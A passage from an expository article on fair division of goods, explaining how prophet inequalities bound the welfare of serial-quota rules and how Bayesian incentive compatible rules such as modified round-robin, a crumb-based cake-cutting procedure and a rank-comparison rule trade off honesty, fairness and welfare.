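The number 0.854 also appears in a gambling problem. A gambler sees several random numbers one at a time and wins the first one she accepts, but she can't go back to one she rejected. A prophet knows all the numbers in advance and takes the largest. A prophet inequality gives the fraction of the prophet's average prize that the gambler can guarantee.

Halpern, Psomas and Zhang noticed that each good in a serial-quota rule goes through the same process. With many goods, a quota acts like a threshold. Ann takes a good if she values it highly enough. Otherwise Ben decides in the same way, and so on until the last person, who takes whatever reaches her. The gambler's best strategy also uses thresholds, so her prize corresponds to the welfare from one good, and the prophet's prize to the best possible welfare.

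Mathematicians had already shown that when the numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, the gambler can guarantee 0.854 of the prophet's prize with two numbers and about 0.745 with three or more. Suitable quotas therefore achieve at least 74.5% of the best possible welfare for groups of any size. If everyone has nearly the same quota and the last person gets slightly more, the allocation is envy-free with high probability, but the guarantee falls to half of the best possible welfare. Nobody has a complete description of the truthful rules for three or more people, so other rules might do better.

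### Honest on average

These rules remain truthful even if people know each other's values exactly. Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, argue that people rarely know that much. They study Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) rules, which require honesty to be best only on average, when the others are honest and their values come from a known distribution. For every person i and every report b_i,

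E[v_i(A_i(v_i, v_−i))] ≥ E[v_i(A_i(b_i, v_−i))],

where the average is over the others' true values v_−i.

Their mechanism is round-robin, except that a person passes when none of the remaining goods is worth anything to her. It is BIC if people's values are independent of each other and everyone's prior is neutral. A prior is neutral if each ranking of the goods is equally likely and no exact value has a positive probability. One person's values for different goods may still be related, as when she divides 1,000 points among them at random.

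Suppose Ann picks first from the four goods and knows only that Ben is equally likely to have any ranking. If she is honest, she picks good a. Ben then takes b with probability 1/3, and she gets c. Otherwise, she gets b. Her average value is 10 + (2/3) × 9 + (1/3) × 4 = 17.33. If she picks b first and hopes to get a later, her average value falls to 9 + (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 4 = 17. When she knew Ben's values, the same lie raised her value from 14 to 19.

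In the general case, Ann's chance of getting a good under a neutral prior depends only on where she ranks it, because relabelling the goods doesn't change how likely the others' rankings are. Ranking a good higher never lowers her chance of getting it. She therefore maximises her average value by reporting her true ranking, which gives her the best chances of getting the goods she values most.

The allocation is always EF1, which no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee with more than four goods. It also satisfies a weaker form of Pareto efficiency that mainly uses people's rankings. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that for two people, the only deterministic truthful rules with even this property let one person take everything she wants.

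They also give a BIC rule for dividing a cake, a divisible good whose parts people may value differently. People arrive one at a time. When the i-th person arrives, each earlier person cuts her piece into i crumbs of equal size and equal value to her, and the newcomer takes the crumb she likes best from each. The earlier people each lose 1/i of their value, and the newcomer gets at least 1/i of the cake by her own measure. Once everyone has arrived, each of the n people therefore has at least 1/n of the cake by her own measure. No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee this, even for two people.

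### Almost all the welfare

For random values, Halpern, Psomas and Zhang propose a rule that gives each good to the person who ranks it highest. The rule is BIC for the same reason as round-robin. In the four-good example, Ann gets a and Ben gets the rest. Social welfare is then 33, the highest possible, compared with 28 under honest round-robin.

With many goods, a person's ranking shows almost exactly where her value for each good falls in the distribution. The rule gives a good to the wrong person only when two people's values for it are close, and the number of misplaced goods grows little faster than the square root of the number of goods. Average welfare therefore approaches 100% of the optimum, and the allocation is envy-free with high probability. The organiser doesn't need to know the distribution. If each person has a different distribution, the organiser must know all of them,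 and the rule comes close to Pareto efficiency instead of maximum welfare.

A BIC rule can't always reach the exact optimum. Suppose Ann and Ben share two goods, and each person's values for them add up to 1, with every division of that total equally likely. Ann values the first good at 0.6. If the organiser maximises welfare, Ann gets this good whenever she reports a higher value for it than Ben does. If she reports honestly, she gets the first good with probability 0.6 and the second otherwise, so her average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 1, she always gets the first good, which is worth 0.6 to her. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that the same problem affects a large family of aims, including maximising Nash welfare, so Spliddit's method isn't BIC even with this simple prior.

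### When beliefs are wrong

A small departure from a neutral prior can make lying worthwhile. Suppose Ann thinks Ben would pick b next with probability 40% if she took a, and would pick a next with probability 30% if she took b. In round-robin, she gets 10 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 17 on average if she is honest, and 9 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 17.2 if she picks b first. Students choosing courses usually know which ones are popular, so neutral priors seem most plausible among strangers dividing unfamiliar goods.

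In round-robin, an honest person keeps her EF1 guarantee even if others lie. The rule that compares rankings has no such safeguard, because if Ann and Ben rank all the goods in the same order, every comparison is a tie and the fixed tie-breaking order gives everything to one of them. With many goods and independent random values, round-robin should also achieve nearly the best possible welfare, because people work down their lists at the same pace and each good tends to go to whoever ranks it highest. Round-robin therefore seems the safer choice.

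Quotas keep people honest whatever they believe, but the welfare and fairness that quotas achieve still depend on the values being random. For two people, Halpern, Psomas and Zhang partly relax the assumption that values are independent. The organiser works out who needs the smaller fraction of the goods to reach half of her total value, and lets her pick until she has slightly more than half of that value. The other person would need at least as many of his own favourites to reach half of his total value, so he is unlikely to value her bundle at more than half unless they want almost exactly the same goods.

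How much welfare quotas lose depends on the distribution of values. With two people and values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, letting Ann pick half of the goods achieves about 94% of the best possible welfare, so a BIC rule could add at most 6 percentage points. If rare, very high values matter most, it could add almost 15 points.
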